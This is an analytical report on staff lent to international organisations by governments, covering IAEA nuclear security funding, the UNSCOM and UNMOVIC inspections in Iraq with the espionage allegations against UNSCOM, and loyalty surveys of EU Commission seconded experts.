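States that oppose the nuclear security programme resist increases in its regular budget, and donors that support it fill the gap. In 2018 the nuclear security division had about $6.9 million from the regular budget and planned to raise $25.2 million from donors. The proportions were almost reversed for the agency's regular programme as a whole, which had $437.9 million from the regular budget and $103.5 million to raise. By keeping the nuclear security programme's regular budget small, opponents left its supporters with more control over what it did.

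### What earmarking does to the work

GAO had warned in reports in 2005 and 2013 that voluntary contributions were unpredictable and came with conditions. The 2013 report also noted that donors often reserved them for specific projects in certain countries, and recommended that the US State Department work with the agency to assess the programme's long-term needs. The State Department disagreed and did not do so.

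IAEA officials told GAO for its 2019 report that they planned activities around donors' conditions instead of the programme's overall needs. Donors mostly paid for direct help to countries and would not cover the support costs behind it. Posts typically lasted two or three years at first, so the division had few long-term staff and lost experience when people left. Several of its staff spent their time writing reports for individual donors.

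American officials replied that the division could do more to shape what donors gave, for instance by showing them a plan for its long-term needs. GAO's findings supported their view. It found that the agency had no detailed guidelines for ranking its security work and answered countries' requests as they came in, as far as money allowed. Without such a ranking, the agency was badly placed to turn down donors who had their own priorities.

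More recent figures complicate the claim that voluntary funding makes the work unpredictable. The table, based on the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*, compares what the agency allotted from the Nuclear Security Fund each year with what it spent. Most of the spending figures are calculated from percentages in the review.

| Year | Allotted (€ million) | Spent (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | about 15 |
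| 2021 | 23 | about 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | about 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | about 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 33 |

The allotments vary widely from year to year, but spending has risen fairly steadily since the pandemic year of 2020. The agency evens out the variation by holding a reserve, which stood at €67 million at the end of 2024, or about two years of spending. The jobs of the trainers and analysts the fund employs are therefore more secure than the yearly allotments suggest. If a donor left, the division would probably have time to wind down the work.

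Earmarking also limits how the agency can use its reserve. In January 2025 it held €67 million but could not start a list of security projects, all of which it had offered to donors, because donors' conditions prevented it from spending the money on them. Contributions free of earmarks for specific activities almost doubled in 2024 to €3.9 million, but were still only 9% of all contributions, up from 8% the year before.

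The programme has become less exposed to any single donor. In 2024 the fund received money from 21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental donors, and 49% of its events had more than one funder, up from 31% in 2023. China and Pakistan contributed in 2024, and Russia in 2023, so the fund is not simply a Western project. However, the number of donors is a poor guide to how much each one gives.

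### An American expert to help set priorities

GAO made five recommendations to the State Department in 2019. It wanted the IAEA to rank its security work, set measurable targets, report the results, find steadier funding and coordinate better with other organisations. The State Department responded in part by paying for a cost-free expert. In July 2021 American officials told GAO that they planned to support a senior person in the IAEA's nuclear security division to help with planning and prioritisation across its work. The expert started in September 2022.

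The programme's priorities depended too much on donors, and the plan was an odd remedy because one of the main donors was now paying for advice on what those priorities should be. The expert's duties included improving the division's performance measures and promoting the agency's coordinating role with member states and other organisations. Under the agency's leaflet, type A experts may not formulate policy or represent the agency. This job was close to both, although a person can help with planning and liaison without doing either.

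There is still a good case for the appointment. The agency lacked a planning system, and GAO had shown that this made it more dependent on whatever donors offered. A competent planner could make the division less dependent on every donor, including the United States. The State Department also pressed for changes that would reduce donors' influence, and by May 2024 it could cite an increase in the division's regular-budget staff. GAO has closed all five of its recommendations as implemented.

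It is hard to say how much the expert contributed. The agency had added numerical targets to a performance report issued in 2022, but the expert arrived only that year, so others probably did most of the work. There is also no evidence that the expert favoured American projects.

The State Department's other approach, encouraging the main donors to meet informally with the agency to discuss how it saw its priorities, raises a more serious question about who sets them. The department told GAO that it thought these meetings more likely to produce good results than negotiating priorities in the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member governing body. But the meetings leave out most of the Board members that oppose the programme or want something different from it. The department may still be right that the Board would argue for months and agree on something vague.

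### Frozen budgets and the case for donor money

Defenders of these arrangements can first cite the agency's tight budget. Since the 1980s, member states have held the regular budget close to zero real growth (increases only for inflation), while the agency has taken on new members, plants to inspect and tasks. Sometimes the budget has not even kept up with inflation. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the Director General asked for an 11.6% adjustment for 2023, when prices were rising fast, and got 6.6%. The draft budget for 2027 has no increase for inflation, which the Group of 77 calculates as a further cut of 3.8%.

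An assessed budget might have been too slow to fund the agency's work in Ukraine, because no one had budgeted for keeping staff at five nuclear sites during a war. Voluntary contributions helped pay for the agency's assistance there, and the staff have remained in place since early in the war. But relying on gifts has a weakness, as contributions for Ukraine fell by €23.2 million in 2024, the largest drop for any single purpose, in a year when the Zaporizhzhia plant came under direct attack.

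The argument that the agency needs donor-supported staff for their rare skills is strongest in safeguards. Thirty of the safeguards department's regular professional staff will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, and few people outside government laboratories and the nuclear industry have handled weapons-usable material. A cost-free expert can fill a gap while the agency trains or recruits a successor. The argument is weaker for an ordinary project manager in an extrabudgetary post, whom the agency could hire on the open market if it had the money.

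Some of the donors helped to freeze the budget, which complicates the budget argument. John Carlson and John Tilemann, in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (2026), trace the freeze to the Geneva Group, an alliance of large, mostly Western contributors. They write that some governments insisted on smaller budgets whatever the consequences, then paid voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital. Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat, was himself seconded to the agency by his government and served as chief of staff to two Directors General.

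American policy fits their account. According to GAO, the United States has opposed real growth in the budgets of all international organisations since 1981. It has also argued for more nuclear security funding from the regular budget. If the total stayed flat, the extra money would have to come from other programmes, most of which have their own defenders. A voluntary contribution avoids that dispute and lets the donor choose the work it funds.

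### Objections from developing countries

The Group of 77 thanks donors, but in May 2026 it warned that relying too heavily on their gifts could harm the agency's effectiveness, independence and long-term work. It also worries that the search for extrabudgetary money will draw funds away from technical cooperation, the programme that matters most to many of its members. Carlson and Tilemann also write that donor money can dilute the agency's neutral character and give donors too much influence over what it does.

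But the Group of 77 contributes to the problem it describes. It wants the regular budget to give equal weight to peaceful uses, safety and safeguards, and more weight to projects that help developing countries. The European Union, whose members are major donors to nuclear security, stresses safety, security and safeguards instead. When neither side can get the regular budget it wants, each relies on voluntary money for the work it favours. The Group of 77 also supports the Director General's efforts to find new donors, so it objects less to gifts than to work that depends on a few donors.

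Assessed funding, the obvious alternative, also became unreliable in 2026. In May, the EU (2026) told a budget committee that members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. They had owed €48.8 million at the end of 2024. Carlson and Tilemann blame late payment by the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget each year. In June, the Director General warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without large payments soon.

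Large contributors can also threaten to withhold their dues, as at the UN. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, three months after its own sites were bombed. Newsday reported, citing Western diplomats, that the United States had raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding if members adopted the text and moved to curtail Israel's rights in the agency. Moving donor-funded posts to the regular budget would not protect them from that kind of pressure.

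## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, before and after loaned staff

The IAEA gives confidential safeguards information only to experts it has appointed as its own staff. The UN did the opposite in Iraq from 1991 to 1999, when its Special Commission (UNSCOM) borrowed nearly all its specialists from governments that went on paying them. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), put its inspectors on UN contracts. The two bodies had almost the same task, so comparing them roughly tests whether information leaves an agency through loaned staff.

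### An inspectorate built from loans

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and ensure they were destroyed, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Many Council members expected the work to take no more than a year. According to UNMOVIC's later review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNSCOM started with no approved budget and only short-term posts. Even so, its first team was in Iraq within two months.

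Normal UN recruitment could hardly have been that fast. The IAEA already employed nuclear specialists, but UNSCOM had no staff. Few people anywhere had made chemical or biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons, and they came from a handful of countries.

Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman, described the arrangement in Krasno's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001). Governments provided and paid the professional staff. The commission paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when UNSCOM asked it to fill the post he took, and it paid him for as long as he worked at the commission. He conceded that the teams had a Western, English-speaking bias, but said those countries had the experts and were willing to send them, while many others refused.

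Governments also lent much of the equipment, including French gas masks, British computers, German helicopters and an American U-2 surveillance plane. They supplied almost all of UNSCOM's satellite images, already interpreted.

A shortage of money explains the staff loans only until 1996. In its early years the commission relied on gifts and on frozen Iraqi assets, including about $60 million that came through the United States. Iraq then began selling oil under UN control, and the Security Council gave UNSCOM 0.8% of the proceeds. At first, sales of about $2 billion every six months brought the commission some $16 million, roughly what it was spending in cash. As the Council let Iraq sell more, UNSCOM's income rose well above its costs.

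UNSCOM used the oil money to pay for aircraft and other things that governments had been lending, but it kept borrowing people, probably partly for convenience. Buchanan recalled that the commission could avoid the UN's recruitment procedures: "We just asked people to come and they came." It still had 112 people on loan in January 1997, and the limits the Assembly set on type II loans later that year did not apply to them.

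### What the inspectors achieved

In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to review the disarmament work in Iraq. Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995, and had the main factory destroyed.

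The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, although important questions remained, especially about biological weapons. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, so they were partly judging their own work. But UNMOVIC's review, with the benefit of hindsight, also found that inspections had largely disarmed Iraq.

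Loaned staff deserve much of the credit. In the early years many countries sent their best experts. Later they tended to send less experienced people, and inspectors were not always available for return visits, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqi officials. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job.

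### The espionage reports

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991. On 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published reports that made the accusation much harder to dismiss. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, which first appeared in the Post, cited confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. They said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Iraq as part of American efforts to undermine the regime.

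Annan's spokesman replied the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), that Annan had "only rumours". The statement noted that Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's head, had categorically denied the allegations. It also said that Annan knew little about UNSCOM's daily operations because the commission answered to the Security Council. His lack of evidence is therefore little help in judging what had happened.

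Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the Clinton administration had acknowledged intercepting the radio traffic of Iraq's security services, and had said that UNSCOM asked it to do so. The Washington Post reported that the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials said that any other intelligence was a by-product of the inspectors' mission, and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard both its banned weapons and its president.

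A more serious allegation followed on 2 March, when the Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that US technicians who installed and ran some of UNSCOM's monitoring equipment had secretly used it to listen to the Iraqi military. Springer points out that this operation, unlike the confirmed one, was said to have happened without UNSCOM's knowledge and to have had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, all denied knowing about it.

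Two other claims went beyond what Washington had confirmed. The January reports said the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, said the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Some later accounts blur the difference between what was confirmed and what was only claimed. The news agency IPS, for example, wrote that American officials had acknowledged that US agents inside UNSCOM planted listening devices, and that these gathered information UN sources called unrelated to disarmament.

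### How the information got out

The confirmed operation could have happened even if every inspector had been on a UN contract rather than on loan, because UNSCOM wanted intercepted messages, the United States could supply them, and whoever ran the equipment could decide what to pass on. The operation reported in March is closer to a staffing problem, because it involved technicians inside the commission who were loyal to Washington. It is unclear whether they were formally on loan or came with the equipment.

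Inspectors on loan could also tell their employers at home what they had seen. Ekéus acknowledged to Krasno that some of what inspectors learned might get back to their governments, and Buchanan said this was "impossible to police". Neither gave an example, but a conversation leaves less evidence than a listening device, so the lack of documented cases is not very reassuring.

Buchanan thought the press had made too much of the spying. He said thousands of people had done difficult and sometimes dangerous work in Iraq, and the allegations made their work look like an American intelligence operation. His complaint seems fair, since the published reports covered a few intelligence operations, not the daily work of most inspectors.

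### An argument for Iraq

In 2002 the Boston Globe wrote that Iraq had accused some inspectors of spying because they stayed on their own countries' payrolls. The media critics at FAIR, who quote the line, call it a garbled version of the charges, since the actual reports were about espionage. But the payroll argument was useful to Iraq because the facts behind it were true and it applied to nearly every inspector, so Iraq did not need evidence against any particular one. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence and, perhaps to a lesser degree, British influence.

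Iraq had good reason to want the inspectors discredited, having admitted in the mid-1990s to concealing its weapons programmes. Before the newspapers published anything, it had already barred American inspectors for a time.

The inspections had already stopped when the press reports appeared. Iraq halted inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before the bombing. According to Buchanan, Iraq had made great progress on the nuclear questions and received no reward for it, so it saw no point in cooperating with UNSCOM either.

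The reports mattered more to what came next. IPS judged that they had "battered the inspectors' credibility" so badly that the United States and Britain could not push for a return to the old arrangement. The Council's decision to replace UNSCOM reflected allegations of bias and spying, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq war. Scoblic (1999), introducing an interview with Butler in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, linked the commission's end to Iraq's refusal to disarm and to a widening rift among Council members over how to deal with Iraq.

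### UNMOVIC's new rules

The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999. Its first chairman was Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA for 16 years. His organisational plan, United Nations (2000), followed the Amorim panel's advice to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to limit the use of staff on loan. The UN would pay the staff, and Article 100 of the Charter, which bans outside instructions, would apply to them. UNMOVIC could borrow people only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. In practice it borrowed very few people, including medical and communications staff.

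| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Governments supplied people when asked | UNMOVIC made the appointments, often of people governments had put forward |
| Pay | The home government, plus a daily allowance from UNSCOM | The UN, from Iraqi oil money |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for all inspectors |
| Intelligence from governments | Many points of entry, in Blix's impression | One office and the chairman |
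| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Commercial images, plus some from governments |

UNMOVIC also kept a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries, whom it could hire at short notice on short UN contracts. This was a sensible way to deal with a shortage of specialist skills. An expert in fermentation equipment might be essential for three weeks and have little to do for the rest of the year, and the roster let UNMOVIC use that person without asking a government to pay.

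The plan required intelligence to flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC could tell governments what it was interested in and ask them to clarify what they had sent, but it would give them nothing in return. Blix explained the system to Scoblic and Rice in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview. He and one specialist would see everything that came in, and anyone else would need the supplier's permission to see it.

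UNMOVIC accepted that this rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information. A government that provides a tip wants to know whether it was any good. Loans may have had a similar effect on UNSCOM, because a government might well hesitate to share intelligence with an office full of other governments' employees. According to the review, UNSCOM had more difficulty showing that it could protect secrets because member states had provided so many of its staff.

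UNMOVIC was funded by the same 0.8% share of Iraqi oil sales that had funded UNSCOM. The Security Council, rather than Iraq, had set the share, and UNMOVIC did not have to ask donors for its budget. It therefore had the money to hire inspectors and buy equipment. The funding did not guarantee that it would do either, since UNSCOM had received the same share for about three years and kept borrowing its specialists.

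### Candidates from governments

Governments still helped choose the inspectors. In November 2002, shortly before inspections resumed, UNMOVIC's spokesman said that governments had provided about half the staff and that the rest had answered advertisements. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002), the team had 270 people from 44 countries, including 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons.

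The British government had told Parliament in October that it knew of seven British nationals working full-time for UNMOVIC. It added that the UN recruited them directly and did not have to tell the government whom it was hiring. The larger number reported in the press may include people on the roster.

An inspector who came from a government laboratory for a few months would probably go back to it, as a UN secondee would. But UNMOVIC gained more control over its inspectors while they worked for it, because it could decline to renew their contracts. Blix also promised to "throw them out" if he found any working for another agency.

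Iraq's foreign minister asked Blix to guarantee that there would be no more spies. Blix replied that UNMOVIC could never rule out infiltration. He was right, since an intelligence service could have told someone to apply for an advertised job there.

### Other explanations

UNMOVIC showed that an inspectorate could work with very few people on loan. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003 it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. But it had more than two years to recruit and train people before Iraq let it in, whereas UNSCOM had only weeks. It also inherited UNSCOM's archives and perhaps a third of its experienced staff, so some of its expertise came from the loans of staff to UNSCOM.

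The threat of war explains Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors much better than the new staffing rules do. Iraq had rejected the resolution that created UNMOVIC, apparently because it offered no certain end to sanctions, which Iraq hoped would erode anyway. It let UNMOVIC in only when American forces were gathering in the Gulf.

The terms of inspection had also changed. The Council still demanded full disarmament, as it had in UNSCOM's resolution, but it was now willing to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated and made progress on the main outstanding issues. Blix said he did not intend to provoke or humiliate Iraq. If Iraqi officials trusted UNMOVIC more than UNSCOM, any of these changes could have been the reason.

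The two cases also don't show whether inspectors on loan leak more than inspectors on UN contracts. Nobody measured how much information left either body, and UNMOVIC changed its contracts, its equipment and its handling of intelligence at the same time. UNMOVIC also spent only four months in Iraq, so the lack of a scandal doesn't mean much. The covert operation in the March 1999 report supposedly began in 1996, so it took about three years to reach the press.

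Some critics worried that the UN would lose its best inspectors because of the reforms. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, said in a 2000 report that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced people out of UNMOVIC, and that Blix was resisting them. Blix confirmed that some governments had wanted a completely new staff and that he had refused. UNSCOM's remaining staff had to compete for their jobs, but about two-thirds of its professionals had already left by April 2000, mostly after the inspections collapsed. The critics were right that experienced staff would be scarce. When inspections resumed, UNMOVIC's field teams and its analysts in New York competed for the same few people.

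The same report argued that the Security Council had given itself a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC than it had with UNSCOM. For example, UNMOVIC had an advisory College of Commissioners whose members served as individuals but sometimes expressed national views. Governments can still put pressure on an inspectorate that no longer depends on them for staff.

The argument that loaned inspectors weakened trust is therefore stronger than the argument that they caused leaks. Even an honest inspector was easy to accuse while a foreign government paid their salary, and a UN contract removed that ground for suspicion. The only leak that Washington confirmed came through intelligence equipment, so the one-way rule and independent sources of information addressed the problem more directly than new contracts did. Gaps remained even then, because UNMOVIC still used American U-2 flights and both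 inspectorates encrypted their messages with help from a member state. They mainly wanted to keep Iraq from reading the messages, and accepted that a few countries with advanced code-breaking might be able to.

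## Whether loaned staff serve the agency or their home employer

The Iraq inspections did not settle whether people on loan are less loyal than an agency's own staff. Political scientists have studied this more directly, mainly by asking people on loan to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whom they feel they work for. Most say the Commission, which is a better result than Hammarskjöld's warning about seconded officials would suggest, but many of the governments that lent these people took little interest in them.

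### What pulls an official each way

The way officials are selected for loans can favour either those loyal to their home employer or those drawn to the agency. A government can choose people who share its views, as China tried to do with its political criteria for UNESCO posts. But officials also volunteer, and those who ask to spend three years in Brussels or Vienna probably like international work more than their colleagues do.

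During the loan, the home employer can influence the official in several ways. It pays the salary, so the official may feel indebted to it. It usually decides the official's next job, which was Hammarskjöld's main concern. It may also stay in touch, so that the official keeps seeing problems the way old colleagues do. The agency has the advantage of daily contact, since the official works on its files, has lunch with its staff and needs their good opinion.

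An agency needs to know which influence is strongest because each calls for a different remedy. Taking over the salary removes the influence of pay, but not the influence of the next job. Longer contracts give people more time to settle in, but officials who expect to go home still have a reason to please their home employer. If daily work matters most, the best remedy may be to treat loaned staff like all other staff.

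In *The 'Parallel Administration' of the European Commission*, Trondal (2001) expected officials on loan to the European Commission to come to identify with it when they take part in its work intensively and for a long time, when its structure and values differ from those of their administration at home, and when their social and physical surroundings in Brussels draw them in. The second condition presumably matters because someone who moves to a very different office has to adapt and can't carry on thinking as before.

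### A simple model of the career motive

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. An official favours the home employer when

R > P + A

R is the career reward the official expects at home for doing so. P is the penalty the official expects from the agency. A is the official's attachment to the agency, measured as the money the official would give up rather than let it down. R and P are expected values, so each is a probability multiplied by an amount.

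Suppose a ministry has lent an official to an agency that is about to criticise one of the ministry's programmes, and the official could soften the criticism. Softening it would raise the official's chance of promotion at home from 20% to 30%. The promotion would be worth €150,000 over the rest of a career, so R is €15,000. There is a 5% chance that the agency would find out, which would cost the official €100,000 in lost work and reputation, so P is €5,000. If A is €12,000, A and P total €17,000, which is more than R, so the official leaves the criticism in.

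Suppose the ministry is following the report closely, and softening it would raise the official's chance of promotion to 40%. R becomes €30,000, and the official softens the report. The agency could prevent this by raising its chance of catching the official from 5% to more than 18%. Or it could try to raise the official's attachment to more than €25,000, about twice its present level. If nobody at the ministry would ever notice the softening, R would be zero, and the official would have no career reason to soften the report.

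The formula does not include who pays the salary, so a UN secondee and someone on a type II loan have the same R if they will return to the same ministry. Avoiding a punishment counts as a reward. A can be negative for someone who feels closer to their home employer than to the agency, and that person may favour the home employer without any reward. The model leaves out people who see the world as their government does and never notice that they are favouring it.

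### When several governments try to influence the same officials

Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, modelled what happens when states reward or punish international officials to pursue the states' own interests. Urpelainen argues that competition between states for this influence is as serious a problem as the officials themselves. Most earlier theory had focused on the officials, who might be biased or drift away from what the member states wanted. In the competition, each state spends money and effort on influencing the officials. Some states may refuse to give the agency any authority because they expect others to have too much influence over it.

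In an example, again with invented numbers, two governments each stand to gain €1 million if an agency decides a case their way, and each has an even chance. If one spends €200,000 on winning over the officials, its chances improve. The other then spends the same amount, and the chances are even again. Together they have wasted €400,000, but neither wants to be the first to stop. A third government that cannot afford €200,000 may decide it is better off outside the agency.

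Suspicion alone can start such a race. Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, argues that states can tolerate each other's influence, and may even trade it, with each dominating the part of the agency it cares about most. But when they cannot see how far the others are using their influence, they assume the worst. To prevent this, states monitor each other from inside the agency. They place loyal staff in parts that another state dominates, or give a senior official with a suspected bias a deputy with the opposite one. Kleine found examples in the Commission's history, including informal quotas to keep a mix of nationalities in each department.

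On this view, officials who report to their home governments may help hold an agency together, because reassured governments have less reason to compete. That could work in an agency that mainly drafts trade rules, but it would work poorly for weapons inspections, where reassuring one member might mean telling it another's secrets.

### The 2011 survey of national experts

Under European Commission rules, a seconded national expert (SNE) is an employee of a public administration or an international organisation whom the Commission borrows for expertise in a particular field. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission generally adds an allowance. In June, the Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026) advertised a 24-month, cost-free post in Brussels.

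In the largest study, *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (2015), Trondal, Murdoch and Geys sent a web survey to all 1,098 experts then at the Commission. The survey ran from January to April 2011, and about 400 experts replied. The researchers chose this group because it seemed the least likely of all the Commission's staff to act independently. The experts could stay for up to six years, but they still belonged to an employer at home and were expected to return.

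Trondal, Murdoch and Geys measured the experts' independence with two pairs of questions. The first pair asked how far the experts felt they acted as representatives of the Commission, and of their country's government, in their daily work. The second asked how much emphasis they put on the best interests of the Commission, and of their home country, when putting forward a proposal. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the answer about home from the answer about the Commission. The scores were more often positive than negative, meaning that the experts more often leaned towards the Commission than towards home.

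The researchers then looked for what lowered the experts' independence. They expected a "revolving door" effect, in which experts who planned to return home would try harder to please their employers there, but they found only weak support for this in the survey. How the Commission treated the experts mattered more. Those who felt treated like permanent staff acted more in line with the Commission's roles and expectations than those who felt treated differently. Experts from federal countries reported less attachment both to their country and to the Commission. The researchers suggest that some of them may feel loyal to a regional government instead, but they had no data to test this.

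They conclude that the experts are fairly independent of their governments in practice. The survey supports this only in a relative sense, because someone who feels strongly like a representative of both sides, but slightly more so of the Commission, gets a positive score. That person could still do a good deal for the government at home.

The finding about equal treatment is useful because an agency can act on it at little expense. In the model's terms, it suggests that attachment is partly under the agency's control. But the survey covered a single point in time, so the cause could run the other way. Managers may give better work to experts who already behave like Commission officials, and people who like the Commission may be more likely to say it treats them well.

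*Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) found that, apart from education, officials' demographic background explained less about whether they saw themselves as experts than the organisation they belonged to. *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016), however, found that nationality still mattered in one way, as experts from countries that wanted to keep more powers at national level were more likely to see themselves as representing their home government. If the same is true of other agencies, the governments that most want to restrain an agency are also likely to send it the people most inclined to help them do so.

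### Loyalty to the home ministry

Three smaller surveys asked about loyalty in more detail. *The Compound Machinery of Government*, by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, combined the answers of all 169 experts surveyed with 50 interviews. One survey, in 2004, covered 72 experts, nearly all from Sweden and Norway. The other two covered 46 Dutch experts then at the Commission and 51 who had gone home. The table shows the percentage who felt fairly or very strongly loyal to each body in the job they held at the time.

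| Loyal to | Nordic experts at the Commission | Dutch experts at the Commission | Dutch experts back home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unit | 84 | 98 | 90 |
| Their Commission department | 84 | 96 | 48 |
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their own profession or field | 77 | 71 | 81 |
| Their home ministry | not available | 73 | 77 |
| Their country's administration | 9 | 33 | 72 |
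| Their country's government | 5 | 13 | 45 |

While at the Commission, the experts felt most loyal to the people they worked with, and few felt strongly loyal to their national government. The researchers point out that the experts' main loyalty was not to whoever paid them, contrary to some earlier work on international officials. One Dutch expert told them that being paid by the Netherlands while owing a duty to the Commission had caused no difficulty.

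But 73% of the Dutch experts at the Commission also felt strongly loyal to their ministry at home, slightly more than felt that way about the Commission as a whole. The researchers class this loyalty as "departmental" rather than national because it concerns a policy field. That distinction makes sense in a study of how the Commission makes decisions, but it is less reassuring for an agency that wants to know whether people on loan still serve their employer, because the ministry is that employer. The survey also found that 51% of these Dutch experts were in touch at least weekly with a ministry at home that dealt with their own subject, compared with 6% of the Nordic experts.

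The last column suggests that loyalty depends heavily on where people currently work. Only 42% of the Dutch experts who had gone home felt strongly loyal to the Commission, and 45% felt that way about their national government. The middle column covers different people, so the figures do not show how any individual's loyalty changed, but the difference is large. The researchers conclude that a loan to the Commission has little lasting effect on loyalty, apart from a general attachment to the EU.

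This pattern is reassuring about officials' work while they are on loan, but not about confidential information, because they may lose most of their loyalty to the agency once they return home.

### When the government at home takes no interest

The interviews offer a good explanation for the weak revolving-door effect. Many experts said that their employers rarely contacted them. One former Dutch expert recalled that a boss from The Hague had visited the same Commission department without stopping by to ask how the work was going. The experts initiated most of the contact, in one case through a newsletter, partly so that the people at home would not forget them when it came to promotions.

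These experts did care about their careers at home, but their employers gave them little reason to skew the Commission's work, so R in the model was close to zero. Suvarierol and van den Berg's chapter on Dutch experts, *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, in the book *The New Eurocrats*, describes balancing national and European interests as a permanent, though sometimes implicit, part of the job. The chapter's conclusion is headed "An underutilised asset".

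Some governments made more use of their experts. Scandinavian and Dutch interviewees thought that France did, and one said that the French government consulted its experts directly, but none of this came from French experts themselves. A Swedish government agency reported in 2001 that Britain had an explicit policy on its experts, which the Cabinet Office coordinated, and used them to influence the Commission. Sweden admitted to having no overall strategy. Dutch experts had been getting more guidance from home over the years.

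The three surveys covered mainly Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, so they largely missed the governments with a reputation for using their experts for their own purposes. The 2011 survey went to experts of every nationality, but those taking instructions from home had good reason not to answer it or to answer untruthfully.

A few interviews give examples of divided loyalty. A former Dutch expert had to assess documents from the ministry that had lent him or her to the Commission. The expert read them critically to improve the documents' chances of success, and felt that this had saved the ministry from serious blunders. The ministry did not appreciate the criticism. It had someone inside the Commission improving its paperwork, even though nobody had broken a promise of independence. An agency could avoid this by giving the file to someone else.

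Another former expert admitted to leaking information to a Dutch organisation, but at the request of the head of unit at the Commission. Commission officials also openly tested proposals on the experts to see how their countries would react. In a third case, which was probably unusual, the ministry in The Hague told its staff to avoid their colleague in Brussels for fear that the expert would pass on classified information.

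### League of Nations staff in 1939

Staff risk nothing by telling a researcher that they feel loyal. Officials of the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, faced a more serious choice in September 1939, after Germany invaded Poland. They could leave with full benefits or stay with organisations whose future was uncertain, and about a quarter stayed.

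Kim and Gray (2025), in *The Determinants of ‘International Men’*, used archival records of pensions and indemnities to compare staff who stayed at the League and the ILO with those who left. In both organisations, people who had previously worked for their home government were much more likely to leave. Longer-serving staff were more likely to stay at the ILO, but not at the League. These results held after Kim and Gray allowed for several other explanations, such as how easily someone could find work elsewhere.

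The study improves on the surveys because it records what people did when they had something to lose. But their choice may not have measured loyalty. An official who had worked impartially in Geneva for years might have gone home to look after family or join the war effort, and another might have stayed because Switzerland was neutral. Most of these people were also the organisations' own employees, so the study provides no direct evidence about loaned staff.

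It does suggest that experts on loan would be among the first to leave in a crisis. Almost by definition, they have worked for a government, and they have usually been at the agency only a short time. The Commission surveys found plenty of loyalty to the host among people who had been there a few years at most, but none of them had to choose between the Commission and a country at war.

Hiring permanent staff did not protect the League from infiltration either. Kim and Gray, drawing on earlier historical work, mention spies among its staff, mostly German, Italian and Japanese.

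### Can the Commission's experience be applied elsewhere?

The Commission is an unusual host. In 2007 it had 1,132 seconded experts and 11,263 permanent policy officials, so the experts joined offices with long-established habits and many colleagues who expected to stay. They worked below head of unit and could not make commitments on the Commission's behalf. UNSCOM, the first Iraq inspectorate, had no comparable permanent staff to absorb loaned staff.

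People who go to the Commission may also be more open to its influence than most. The experts had often dealt with it before they arrived, and some had asked to go. Trondal and his co-authors accept that this, rather than the experts' time in Brussels, may explain part of their attachment to the Commission. They also warn that experts may have described themselves too favourably, which would make national representatives seem rarer among them than they are.

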